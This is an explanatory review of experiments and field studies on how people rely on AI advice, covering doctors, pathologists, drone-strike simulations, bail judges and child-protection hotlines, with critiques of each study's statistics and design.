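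Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to people weighing the effort of solving the maze against the reward. If so, making the work easier should reduce overreliance, as paying more did. Half of the participants saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, so they could see if it crossed a wall. This reduced overreliance more than the larger bonus did.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example of such a problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting one to others. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for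 adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

In another of their experiments, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in a group with neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But wrong advice still lowered the rewarded group's accuracy, from 64.2 percent without the chatbot to 45.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong answer.

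The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, but the feedback probably mattered a good deal, because someone who copies an answer and then learns that it was wrong has direct evidence that the chatbot makes mistakes. Rewards and feedback together also raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on problems people attempted without the chatbot. By contrast, *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, which tested ways of improving people's reasoning without AI, reports only a small benefit from paying for accuracy.

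Many high-stakes decisions also have deadlines. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per problem, those with access to the chatbot solved 38.9 percent, compared with 51.9 percent without a time limit. The deadline didn't make people consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more often. But those who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure usually failed to find the right one. The deadline seems to have lowered accuracy mostly by preventing people from solving the problems themselves.

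Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, expected higher stakes to reduce overreliance but found signs of the opposite. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then again with recommendations from an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. For the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50, and the accuracy threshold was 90 percent.

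Johnson measured overreliance as the share of wrong final diagnoses among the images that the AI got wrong. Since this includes mistakes that participants would have made anyway, Johnson also used two measures that cover only initial disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is how often a participant who was wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is how often a participant who was right at first kept that answer against the AI's wrong one.

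Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI on 21 images, of which the AI is right about 12 and wrong about 9. If the participant switches to the AI's answer on 8 of the 12 and keeps their own on 3 of the 9, they score 67 percent for AI reliance and 33 percent for self-reliance. Someone who switched on two-thirds of the images at random would get the same scores on average. Two scores that add up to 100 percent therefore show no ability to tell good advice from bad, while a higher total shows some.

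Median AI reliance was 61 percent in the low-stakes group and 67 percent in the raised-stakes group, while median self-reliance was 42 and 33 percent, respectively. These medians suggest that neither group could tell good advice from bad much better than chance, and that the raised-stakes group followed the advice more often. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one in self-reliance came close (p = 0.054). The difference in overreliance was significant, but an effect of the reported size in 52 people implies a p-value only just below 0.05. If a few participants had behaved differently, the self-reliance result could have become significant, or the overreliance result could have lost its significance. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

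The raised-stakes group also took longer to decide when it had the AI's advice. Johnson reports this difference as significant, but an effect of 0.44 standard deviations in groups of 24 and 28 would usually give a p-value above 0.1. In the low-stakes group, participants who spent longer on a decision were more likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice. According to the paper's summary, raised-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. In its statistical model, however, the estimates for that group almost exactly cancel out, which implies that extra time neither helped nor hurt them.

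The groups had different accuracy targets as well as different stakes. Someone who copied the AI on every image would have been right 70 percent of the time, earning part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but nothing in the raised-stakes group. The raised-stakes participants therefore had less to gain from copying the AI, so their apparent extra reliance on it is hard to explain as a sensible response to the pay.

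In a different paper, *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion with the same two measures. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's verdict and judged again. Some received fixed pay. Others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each mistake, either 80 cents out of $2 or 10 cents out of $1. In the first experiment, with 85 people, participants facing the larger penalty switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay, and did not give in to wrong advice significantly more often. Participants facing the smaller penalty gave in to wrong advice more often than those on fixed pay.

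These effects were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (complete separation). Effects this small would not normally be detectable in 85 people, so the tests presumably counted individual decisions instead of participants. Final accuracy was 48 or 49 percent however people were paid, no better than chance. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, and the benefit of the larger penalty was no longer significant. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75 percent of submissions, for reasons such as inattention or using AI to answer open questions, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than most.

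### Why the results differ

Higher stakes can make someone less willing to choose a machine and more careful when using it, but no better at resisting its mistakes. A manager facing a grave decision might prefer a consultant to a program. If the company insists on the program, the manager may study its output for longer than usual and still accept a wrong answer because there is nothing to check it against. An experiment could therefore find either reduced use of machines or overreliance, depending on whether it recorded only the manager's first choice or only the final answer.

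How people receive advice also affects what an experiment can measure. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw points out that showing people a hypothetical AI answer differs from letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. In Filiz and colleagues' experiments, students chose an adviser but never saw any advice. Johnson's participants saw the AI's recommendation for every image and couldn't avoid it. Marcoccia and colleagues used both arrangements, and stakes had similar effects on how often people declined to answer in Studies 3 and 4.

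The experiments on accepting wrong advice differ in whether extra effort could reveal a mistake. A patient participant can solve a maze or a reasoning problem, and in both cases people rejected more bad advice when they had more to gain. Thinking harder can't reveal the colour of an animated turtle, but someone who remembers it can decide to trust that memory. Higher stakes led to a small improvement in that task. Participants could hardly tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, and the stakes made no difference to their accuracy. Johnson's block creatures had visible symptoms, but participants could barely tell when the AI's advice was wrong, so it was probably hard to check.

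This pattern comes from a few experiments that also differed in pay, feedback and design. A direct test would vary both the stakes and the ease of checking in the same experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both in the maze experiment, but they tested each effect separately and did not test whether one depended on the other.

If the pattern holds, an insurer that penalises clerks for expensive mistakes may slow them down without helping them catch more of the software's errors.

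### Whether cents or a story can stand in for a life

Researchers often use bonuses to imitate the pressure of real decisions without testing whether the bonuses create that pressure. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with the help of AI. Bonuses appeared in 52 of them, and 36 described using pay for a purpose such as simulating stakes or making the task more realistic. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few studies that varied the pay had mixed results. For example, one found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust.

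Bonuses and stories imitate different parts of a real decision. When a judge wrongly detains someone, the defendant suffers most of the harm, while the judge may face a successful appeal or a damaged reputation. A bonus resembles the judge's risk, because the person who makes the mistake bears the loss. A story about a dying patient or a failing company resembles the harm to the defendant, but nobody suffers it. Hüholt and Szech's comparison of real and hypothetical donations suggests that a story may also have a different effect from the consequences it describes.

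The sums of money are also small. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could win or lose at most 60 cents. That was more than the basic payment of 30 pence, so it may have mattered to people who do such tasks for money, but it is far less than people stand to lose when their careers are at risk. The researchers acknowledge that larger or reputational stakes might narrow the gap between people with AI and those without it. Filiz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that paying €8 instead of €4 for a success would hardly matter in their experiment, but they didn't test this. A fiftyfold difference in pay did change behaviour in the maze experiment, where everyone experienced both amounts and could compare them.

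Even if 10 cents makes people slightly more careful, a threat to someone's life may not make them far more careful, because the effect needn't keep growing with the stakes. Haduong and Smith discuss choking, in which people perform worse under heavy pressure, often because of anxiety. They saw no sign of it, but their stakes were only a couple of dollars, and researchers can't ethically expose participants to the pressure that a surgeon faces.

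Participants also have to believe in the stakes. Johnson told participants that their bonus depended on their accuracy, then paid everyone £4.50, and Haduong and Smith gave everyone a flat $5 bonus. Equal bonuses are fair to participants, but the stakes work only if people don't suspect that everyone will get the same amount. Johnson's participants also rated how important the diagnoses were, and the median was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so the low-stakes group may already have taken the task as seriously as it could. If so, the experiment barely changed the stakes participants felt, which would be another reason to expect weak results.

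Some researchers have tried to make people feel at risk without putting them in danger. Lee and See's definition of trust involves vulnerability, and someone answering questions at a keyboard usually has little reason to feel vulnerable. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which participants work at different simulated heights and may fall if they make a mistake. This gives them a more immediate sense of danger than a written warning, but they still know they can take the headset off.

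Researchers can also study stakes using records of actual work, where the consequences are real, by comparing how the same professionals use the same tool in grave and minor cases. But grave cases tend to differ from minor ones in other ways too. If a doctor overrules a program more often in emergencies, the doctor may be responding to the danger, or the program may be worse at handling emergencies.

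## Experiments in which the machine is wrong

To find out how often people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers can give participants cases with known answers and attach advice to each one, making some of the advice deliberately wrong. They then compare participants' accuracy on the cases with wrong advice with their accuracy when the advice is right or when they work alone.

The measured harm from wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors read 75 percent of scans correctly alone, 85 percent with correct advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. Accuracy is 45 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, but only 35 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 10 are the benefit of correct advice, and researchers can't separate the two without measuring how accurately doctors read scans alone.

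This kind of experiment comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka and their colleagues used flight simulations in which automated aids sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction, while other instruments showed what was happening. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring, quotes at length their definition of automation bias, which covers people's errors in both situations. *Check the box!* summarises another simulation, in which two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people who decided alone.

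### Experience and training

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

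| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The overall figures are averages of the other two columns, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong advice best but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with it. There were only five of them, so their average is imprecise. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers also acknowledged having no readings without AI. The 60-point gap among inexperienced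 radiologists therefore includes an unknown benefit from correct advice.

A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable when working alone but only 23 percent with the AI. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 percent, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage comes from just 30 ratings, but the comparison isolates the harm from wrong advice, which experience seems to have prevented.

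Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against misses. A false alarm directs the reader to a spot where an expert may recognise a harmless variation, but after a miss the reader has to find the problem without a prompt. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which is the weak form of automation bias.

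Inexperienced readers may also have the most to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI's help. Keeping AI away from junior doctors would protect them from its errors but deprive them of that benefit.

AI's mistakes can still mislead physicians who have been trained in using it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of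 the six cases.

Physicians who received altered recommendations on three cases averaged 73.3 percent on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9 percent for physicians who received only unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the difference on those cases would average about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1 percent of the time with altered recommendations and 90.5 percent with unaltered ones.

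Using the model was optional, and about 70 percent of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Optional use is closer to how a doctor uses a chatbot than advice that appears automatically. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course made them more careful. It also had no group without AI, so its 14-point difference, like the 60-point difference in the mammography experiment, may include some benefit from correct advice.

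### Time pressure

Doctors often work in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on the 28 pathology experts whose switches to an AI's answer did slightly more harm than good. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

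The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Without a countdown, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with one it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Experts switched from a correct assessment to the AI's wrong one 38 times, equally often with and without the countdown.

The resulting mistakes were larger under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a more severe form of automation bias, but they didn't test the difference statistically. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

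The researchers also measured how far experts moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). An expert who first estimated 20 percent, saw an AI estimate of 40 percent and settled on 30 percent would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Experts with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, after accounting for their confidence. Experts who were more confident in an AI-assisted answer had usually moved further towards the AI, so their confidence did not show that they had checked the answer independently.

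Nobody repeated the task without AI, which makes all of these measures harder to interpret. People's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so some experts would have crossed the 25 percent line anyway, and a few of the 38 harmful switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Any change of mind also raises the reliance score above zero, even if the expert moved away from the AI's estimate. Hasty estimates are probably less consistent, which could raise the score under time pressure even if experts didn't rely on the AI any more than before.

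Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which it increased people's dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit didn't make people follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, and a countdown may not have the same effect.

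### Judging before seeing the advice

If people overweight a machine's answer because they see it first, having them reach their own answer beforehand might help. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), using a system that gradually broke down. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The participants read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal.

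The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that nine were right for the first 10 recordings, six for the next 10, five for the next and none for the last. In the final block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

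Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that judging first would help people reject wrong advice. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is weak evidence that judging first lowers accuracy and no evidence that it helps.

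In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so people made a mistake whenever they agreed with the AI. People who had judged first ended up agreeing with it on 48 percent of the recordings. Their initial answers were about as accurate as at the start, so they would have done better to ignore the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the machine. Their confidence in their initial answers fell during the experiment, although the answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. To a doctor who believes a system is 96 percent accurate, each disagreement looks like evidence of their own mistake. Doctors who commit to an answer first can easily see when the system disagrees, but they still don't know which answer is right.

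A series of disagreements is more informative than a single one. Suppose a doctor is right about 75 percent of recordings and the AI about 96 percent, with independent errors. They should disagree on about 27 percent of recordings, but on 75 percent if the AI is always wrong. Participants who judged first could have noticed that increase, but only a third reported a decline in the AI's reliability, even when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Across both groups, six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without being asked.

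Participants sometimes trusted the AI too little, as well as too much. In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and participants were less accurate, so they must have overruled some of its correct answers. In the later blocks, they accepted enough of its wrong answers to do worse than people working alone.

The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings, always in the same order. Real faults may be milder and may come and go, which would make them harder to spot. But a doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient and look at other results. Schlicker and colleagues can't say how much of the poor performance in the last block came from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the mismatched pictures.

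### Decisions about lethal force

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice that contained no information. Across two experiments, 558 participants each took part in 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. Eight images flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

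The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and said the final decision was the participant's. Participants did not learn during the mission whether they or the robot had been right.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
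| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot agreed with participants in half of the rounds, and they then almost always kept their answer. Over all rounds, accuracy therefore fell by about half as much as in the table, to roughly 63 percent in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second. Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had identified enemies, which suggests that they took the imagined deaths seriously, but most participants still deferred to the robot.

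The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, people deferred equally often to a life-sized robot in the room and to a projection of one. In the second, they reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications when a talkative humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Their opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own as 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves deferred more.

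Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time, paired with a robot that is right 90 percent of the time, should expect about four disagreements in 12 rounds, and would see six or more about one time in six. The experiments therefore measured how much people trust an untested machine when they are unsure of themselves, not whether they would keep trusting it after seeing it fail. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't design the task to imitate military targeting. A soldier with time to re-examine an image could look for evidence against the advice, whereas these participants had only their memory of a symbol.

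Because all of the advice came from robots, the experiments also can't show whether people would have deferred as readily to a person. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) compared advice from humans and AI. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified 10 aircraft, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, which was correct or incorrect at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

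Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two answers, so it contradicted people about half the time. They therefore changed their answer in at most about 46 percent of disagreements, less often than Holbrook and colleagues' participants. The practice rounds may have helped by showing people how well they could do the task, since those who did better in practice changed their answers less. People had no general preference for the machine, since they followed a well-tested human most often and were more likely to follow an AI than a human only when the adviser was still in training.

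Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' background in AI with questions about their knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors controlled for, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know its limits. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

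The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were right to. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the lower rate among knowledgeable people as appropriate reliance, but the rate would be just as low if those people rejected good and bad advice equally. Participants also had their knowledge before the study, so some other difference between beginners and experts could explain the pattern. If knowledge is responsible, a short course could make newcomers more inclined to follow a machine, which is another reason to want an untrained group in the trial with Pakistani physicians.

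People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which had a shorter time limit and hid more of the aircraft. Because both features changed together, it's unclear whether the time pressure or the poorer view caused the increase.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

People who defer to a usually accurate system may be behaving sensibly even though they will sometimes follow its mistakes. The mammography experiment is especially open to this objection because its AI was designed to be wrong in 12 of 40 cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that need further testing. The review counts a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden as demonstrated evidence. In that trial, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0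 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened.

The objection is right about overall accuracy, which depends on how often the AI errs. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists judged about 62 percent of cases correctly with an AI that erred in 30 percent of them. If the AI erred in only 2 percent and they responded to each suggestion in the same way, they would judge 78 percent correctly. A hospital can still use the experiment to estimate what share of the AI's errors readers catch, which it needs to know to decide whether human review is worthwhile.

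Even that estimate may not carry over to a more reliable system. Readers have a reason to keep checking when they meet an error every few cases, but may stop if they meet only one a month. The artificial error rate could therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. But participants may also check less in an experiment because no patient will suffer from a mistake.

Researchers can avoid choosing an error rate by using a working model and leaving its mistakes alone. Rosbach and colleagues did this by training an AI on one collection of breast-cancer images and then using it on images from several. The AI was highly accurate on about half of these images and made substantial errors on the rest. Their figure of 7 percent for harmful switches is 38 out of 560 assisted estimates. A harmful switch was possible only when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong,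 but the 560 estimates include other cases too, so the risk in that situation must be higher than 7 percent.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also used a real model. It had performed well on its test images but was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. That 43 percent error rate was higher than the one Dratsch and colleagues had invented. 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take and often interpret X-rays, first judged the images without help and then saw the AI's answers. The answers improved their accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at images showing an injury or disease.

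Both models came from researchers, so little can be inferred from their error rates about commercial products. But similar mistakes occur in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

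Whether it is reasonable to defer also depends on what else people could have done. In the main part of the mammography experiment, someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time, more often than the inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists and about as often as the very experienced ones. Deferring less would have helped the radiologists only if they could have told which suggestions to reject.

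Physicians can also lose a great deal of accuracy by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians who had access to it gained little of its advantage. Counting only cases of wrong advice would miss this loss.

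Deference is harder to defend when people have specific evidence against the machine. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians in a chest X-ray experiment followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) went further by showing physicians the result of every decision, which Holbrook and colleagues' participants did not see.

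In the first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

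The physicians treated 89 percent of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56 percent of the others. On average, each physician left about 13 patients with the low-sensitivity label untreated, and as a result between six and seven fewer patients recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

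It was reasonable for the physicians to take the labels seriously at first. But each treated about 17 patients with the low-sensitivity label, of whom about 12 would usually recover, and could compare them with the 13 left untreated. Their final rating of the drug for this group was almost perfect. They overrated it for the other group, where they had followed the AI's labels and left only about three patients untreated. This gave them little idea how many would have recovered without the drug, and so limited the evidence that could have exposed the labels as wrong.

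In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for either group. Physicians again generally trusted the AI's labels and failed to recognise that the treatment was useless.

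## Courts, child protection and hospitals

The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' simulation trusted an AI's labels even though the results of their own decisions contradicted those labels. In real cases, however, judges and clinicians often disregard a machine's advice, sometimes when it is right.

To find out whether advice helps, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They can't just compare judges who use a risk score with judges who don't, because the two groups may handle different cases. The more convincing field studies rely on an event that changed the advice but not the cases, such as a lottery or a software fault, or on a court that assigns similar cases to different judges.

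### Sentencing and bail

Virginia gives judges a score that estimates how likely a person convicted of a felony is to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentencing changed when the state adopted it. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores. Another change at the time, such as a new crime policy, could also have affected sentencing, but a general shift towards harsher or milder sentences would have moved both groups in the same direction, so the scores are the likelier cause.

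Judges were also consistently more lenient towards young defendants than the scores implied. The tool rated these defendants as high risk because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, on the view that young people are less to blame for what they do. This leniency was a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge who also cares about blame could have fully understood the score and still departed from it.

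The state got little of what it wanted from the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges were explicitly told that the tool was supposed to lower prison populations, according to the Harvard data science initiative's summary of a lecture by Stevenson (HDSI, 2021). Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less.

Judges can also depart from advice because they misjudge the risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in a US city where judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this by comparing lenient and strict judges who had received similar defendants more or less by chance.

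In a simplified example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining. The lenient judge releases 950 of them, and 30 percent of those miss court or commit a new offence, so the rate for the whole group must be close to 30 percent. The strict judge releases only 400. If that judge can pick out the safer defendants, far fewer than 30 percent of the 400 should miss court or commit a new offence. If 30 percent do, the judge has done no better than choosing at random.

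In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the others seemed to overreact to striking details. Banning overrides would therefore make most judges' decisions more accurate, but it would make the best judges' decisions less accurate.

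*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. Preliminary data suggested that the score might prevent unnecessarily harsh decisions about women and make the judge stricter with men rated as risky.

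*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) later analysed the trial to test whether the score made the judge's use of cash bail more accurate. Cash bail requires a defendant to deposit money to be released. The judge makes a mistake by requiring it from someone who would have behaved well without it, or by not requiring it from someone who then offends. Only the second kind of mistake can be observed, but random assignment still allows a comparison of total mistakes with and without the score.

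In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 cases are split at random, and a judge decides 1,000 with the score and 1,000 without it. Without the score, the judge demands bail in 300 cases, and 140 of the other 700 defendants offend. With it, the judge demands bail in 320 cases, and 130 of the other 680 offend. Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend without bail. If that number is 200, the judge without the score demands bail from 60 of them and from 240 people who don't need it. Counting the 140 who offend, that makes 380 mistakes. With the score, the judge demands bail from 70 of the 200 and from 250 people who don't need it, which also makes 380 mistakes when the 130 who offend are counted. If the number is 220 instead of 200, both totals fall by 20, so the comparison doesn't depend on the unknown number.

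Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy in the actual trial, and that following them automatically would generally have led to more mistakes than leaving the judge in charge. This is compatible with the finding that most judges' overrides do harm, because Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people. That comparison tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. A tool can rank defendants well and still make many mistakes by recommending bail for too many of them.

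*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, concludes that these tools have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to advice.

### Child-protection hotlines

American hotlines receive more than four million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, too many to investigate them all. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania takes about 15,000 of them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the county uses a tool to estimate how likely an investigation is to end with the child's removal from home. Staff see this estimate and decide whether to send an investigator. Missing a case can be fatal, and investigating unnecessarily puts a heavy burden on a family.

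For a time, a fault made the tool display wrong scores for some calls. The fault didn't change what callers said or what the records contained, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could use it as an unplanned experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they worked out what the scores should have been and compared how staff treated calls with correct and incorrect scores.

The tool influenced staff, whose decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could have done this without noticing a fault in the tool, because someone who reads a family's file and finds little cause for concern may disagree with a high score.

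This is better evidence about real work than an experiment with planted errors, because children's safety depended on the decisions and staff had no reason to suspect a test. However, the fault did not assign errors at random. It may have affected families with certain kinds of records more than others, and staff may have found errors in those records unusually easy to spot.

Two randomised trials have since tested whether such scores protect children. In the first, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), child-protection workers deciding which of 4,681 cases to investigate had access to an algorithm for some of them. Access reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment, and admissions for child injuries fell by 29 percent. Child-protection services also investigated fewer Black children.

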